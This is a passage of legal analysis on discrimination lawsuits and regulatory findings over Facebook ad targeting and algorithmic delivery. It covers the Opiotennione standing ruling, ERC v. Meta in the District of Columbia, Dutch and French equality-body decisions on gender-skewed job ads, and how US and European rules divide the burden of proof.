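The leading ruling concerns ad targeting. Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman, was looking for a rental home around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property management companies aimed their Facebook ads at people aged 50 or younger. She never saw the ads and eventually bought a home. When she learned how the companies advertised, she sued them, but not Facebook, under local civil rights and consumer laws.

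In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), a three-judge Fourth Circuit panel unanimously ruled against Opiotennione, who had sued over apartment ads she wasn't shown. Judge Allison Rushing wrote that "Millions of people could say the same" about not seeing the ads, including many under 50. Opiotennione argued that she was injured by losing an equal chance to receive them. The judges answered that belonging to the disfavored age group wasn't a personal injury, because otherwise everyone over 50 could sue. She hadn't asked the companies for information or searched for their apartments, but had waited for ads to appear in her News Feed. The same information was also on the buildings' public websites.

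The judges distinguished Vargas's case because she had run a search and received fewer ads than the friend beside her. Only two of the three judges in Vargas's own case sided with her. The third, John Owens, would have dismissed it because she hadn't said whether the ads her friend saw were paid, and only paid ads used the targeting tools. The majority thought she could prove that later.

Facebook's delivery algorithm helped the landlords in *Opiotennione*. Besides setting an age limit for their ads, the landlords had targeted people by interests such as pets and luxury goods, and Facebook then chose which of the targeted users received each ad. The judges therefore considered it speculative that Opiotennione would have seen the ads without the age limit. A plaintiff who sued the platform over delivery would avoid part of this difficulty, because she would be challenging the algorithm itself.

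She would still struggle to show that it had affected her personally. In the earlier example of an apartment ad in Ohio, even delivery would have doubled the number of Black users who saw the ad, from 750 to 1,500. But 29,250 eligible Black users missed the ad, and if all the original viewers had still seen it, even delivery would have reached only 750 more, or about one in 39 of those who missed it. Almost none of them could prove that they were among the 750, even though the group's loss is easy to measure.

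The two settlements may have made this harder for people looking for homes. Meta agreed to let anyone search all its housing ads, so it could argue, as the landlords did, that the information was always available. A federal court in California had dismissed Opiotennione's earlier case against Facebook, over ads for financial services, for lack of a personal injury.

State courts can set more generous rules on who can sue. Liapes hadn't searched Facebook for insurance, and someone had to tell her which ads she had missed, but the California judges accepted that she had suffered discrimination. She could name particular ads and say that she wanted the product and qualified for it. The District of Columbia goes further by letting some organizations sue on behalf of consumers, so no individual has to prove that she would have seen an ad.

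### The college-ad case against Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, used that rule to bring a case about delivery alone. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), filed on 11 February, accuses Meta of showing Black users a disproportionate share of the ads for for-profit colleges, while white users get more of those for public ones. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found the same pattern in their paired tests of college ads. The group doesn't accuse the colleges of excluding anyone.

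The plaintiff's case combines two District of Columbia statutes. The Human Rights Act forbids a place of public accommodation to deny anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of its services because of race. The definition of public accommodation covers free services and businesses without premises, so it can include a social network. The Consumer Protection Procedures Act forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices. Courts in the District have allowed plaintiffs to treat a violation of another statute, including the Human Rights Act, as an unlawful trade practice when it occurs between a merchant and a consumer.

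The Equal Rights Center argues that personalized ads are one of the services Meta provides in return for people's data, and that Black users receive a worse version. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* quotes the group as calling the services "separate and unequal". Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant and valuable to them, but the group claims this is deceptive because Meta doesn't tell them that race partly determines which college ads they see.

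On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected all of Meta's arguments and refused to dismiss either claim (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

Meta first argued that the group hadn't identified any consumers who could have sued for themselves. It said there were "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received the ads, or had gone on to attend for-profit colleges and been harmed by it. Judge Williams replied that the consumer law lets a public interest organization sue on behalf of a class of consumers, and that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District are such a class. She thought Meta's point about numbers concerned whether the group would win, which she didn't have to decide yet.

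Meta also argued that the group had relied on the wrong part of the Human Rights Act. A separate provision forbids publishing an ad that "indicates" that a business will refuse people because of a protected trait. Meta would win under that provision, because an ordinary college ad indicates no such refusal. But the group objected to how Meta chose the audience, not to the ads' content, so Judge Williams applied the general ban on unequal service and called the group's claim under it "archetypal".

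Meta also said that the group had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Judge Williams found that the group had named a practice, the use of the delivery algorithm to steer ads, and had connected it to a disparity in who saw them. She cited earlier cases in which judges told plaintiffs to isolate the practice that caused a disparity, but she didn't ask the group to say which part of the algorithm was responsible. She also didn't discuss what might justify the disparity. Meta will presumably argue later that relevance does.

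On deception, Meta argued that the group hadn't identified any false statements and that the statements it complained of weren't misleading. Judge Williams listed the alleged misrepresentations and noted that the group didn't have to prove anyone was actually misled. This doesn't fully answer Meta's argument, because one of the provisions still requires a "tendency to mislead", and Meta could say that an ad is "relevant" in the ordinary sense if the user is likely to click on it.

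Her ruling on Section 230 matters most for other ad delivery cases. She followed a 2024 decision by Neal Kravitz, another judge of the same court, in a separate case the District brought against Meta. Under that decision, the immunity covers only harm from particular content posted by others. The alleged harm from the college ads came from Meta's choice of whom to show them to, not from their content. Meta could have steered nothing if colleges hadn't bought ads, but both judges considered that connection too loose for the immunity to apply.

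Judge Williams's ruling is unusually clear support for the view that delivery is the platform's own conduct, but it is open to challenge. When she ruled, neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the point, and she noted that neither side had asked her to depart from her colleague's reading. A court that followed *Force* or *M.P.* might decide that steering ads is part of publishing them.

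The judge had to accept the group's allegations as true, including that Meta can infer users' race and steers ads because of it, but the group would need evidence to win at trial. The paired tests of college ads are good evidence that Meta's delivery differs by race, but the researchers ran them on voters outside the District and couldn't see whether Meta's models inferred race or used other data that correlated with it. A disparate-impact claim wouldn't require proof that race was the reason for the difference. The group might find support for either theory in Meta's internal records, and Meta's easiest chance to avoid handing them over has passed.

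Judge Williams gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint and both sides until 2 September to propose a schedule. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing, and no later ruling seems to be public.

*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) presents the order as a model for suits in other states. Brody led the legal team that investigated and developed the case, so he isn't a neutral observer. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, disclosed that it receives donations from Meta. Brody points out that consumer law could offer another route if courts cut back disparate-impact claims. In 1968 the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they wouldn't rent to Black tenants.

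Brody also answers the relevance defence with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railroad had reserved only a few dining-car seats for Black passengers and defended this by citing low demand. The Supreme Court held that low average demand did not justify refusing to serve a particular passenger. Brody argues that a platform likewise can't withhold a college ad from someone because people of the same race tend to click on it less. The comparison is strongest if Meta's models use or infer race, because the railroad openly separated passengers by race, whereas a model that ranks each user by past clicks is at least presented as assessing people individually.

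### The Dutch decision

In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to examine Facebook's job ads. The Institute, the country's equality body, can investigate a complaint from an organization, so neither group had to find a woman who had missed a particular vacancy. In their petition, they called the ad algorithm a "black box", according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

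The evidence came from Global Witness, which had run untargeted ads for real Dutch jobs that reached very different mixes of men and women. On 18 February 2025, the Institute decided that the group's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook in Europe, then had to rebut the presumption, and the Institute found that it had failed.

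Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm for the two groups, summarized the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job ads to users counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta itself must provide it without discriminating. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures against it, and that Meta hadn't shown that it had done so. In the United States, HUD's three-step test includes no such duty. A US company might hesitate to look for skew because a plaintiff could later use what it found.

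According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that data on users' gender can be part of the algorithm and didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Under European law, treating someone worse because of their sex is *direct discrimination*, which a company can rarely justify. If the algorithm used gender to decide who saw a vacancy, the groups might have had an argument for direct discrimination. The Institute's finding of indirect discrimination was safer because it didn't require the Institute to know how much the algorithm relied on gender.

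The Institute's decisions don't legally bind the parties, and it can't fine anyone. The groups would have to go to court to compel Meta to act. A Dutch judge would then normally take the Institute's decision seriously and explain any disagreement with it. Press reports can make the decision sound stronger than it is. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, for example, reported that the Institute had "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm.

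The Institute had already considered a self-learning algorithm in 2023, in a case about the dating app Breeze. Breeze's operators suspected that their matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze must prevent the discrimination, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

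The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) ruled against Meta, but under Dutch law the employer may also be responsible for the same skewed audience. In its guidance *Recruiter of computer?*, the Institute warns employers that they are responsible if an algorithm they use to recruit staff discriminates, even by accident. The guidance is about recruitment in general, so it doesn't specify how much an employer must do about a delivery algorithm it can't inspect.

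### The French decision

Global Witness made a similar complaint in France with two women's organizations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. On 10 October 2025, the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination by sex. The Defender wrote that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). That wording sounds closer to direct than indirect discrimination.

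According to Reuters, the Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure their job ads don't discriminate, and gave them three months to report what they had done. That deadline fell in early 2026. A recommendation is weaker than a court order. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

Global Witness had first complained in Britain, where it asked the equality and data protection regulators to investigate after its 2021 tests. Neither appears to have ruled on whether Facebook's ad delivery was lawful.

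### Who has to prove what

The Dutch and French bodies reached findings on evidence that might not have been enough in a US court, partly because of how European law divides the burden of proof. A complainant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that it didn't discriminate. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

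| What someone has to show | US disparate impact in housing | European indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The disparity | The plaintiff proves it | The complainant establishes facts that suggest it |
| Its cause | The plaintiff traces it to a practice of the defendant | The complainant points to the practice, and the defendant must then rebut the presumption |
| A justification | The defendant proves it | The defendant proves it |
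| Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists | The plaintiff proves that one does | The defendant shows that its own practice was necessary |

The difference over cause matters most for ad delivery. Global Witness's tests couldn't separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from the effects of users' earlier clicks or the prices that rivals paid. A US defendant could therefore argue that the plaintiff hadn't shown "robust causality". In the Netherlands, this uncertainty counted against Meta, because Meta had the information that could have resolved it.

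In a 1989 case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, the European Court of Justice ruled that if workers can't understand a pay system and women earn less on average under it, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Meta's ad system is less opaque than that because Meta publishes its auction formula, but outsiders still can't check the predictions or bids that determine who sees a particular ad.

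Identifying a victim also matters less in European law. In 2008, the same court ruled that a Belgian company had discriminated by publicly saying it wouldn't hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. Opiotennione's case failed in the United States because she couldn't show a personal injury, but a campaign group in Europe may be able to bring a similar complaint without naming anyone who missed an ad.

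These rules make it easier to obtain a finding of discrimination, but skewed delivery isn't necessarily illegal throughout Europe. Meta could still try to prove that its algorithm is a necessary way of showing people relevant jobs, and a court might accept better evidence than Meta gave the Dutch Institute. Meta could also dispute which law applies. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services exempts the content of advertising, so a European court may have to decide, much as Judge Williams did, whether the choice of who sees an ad is part of its content.
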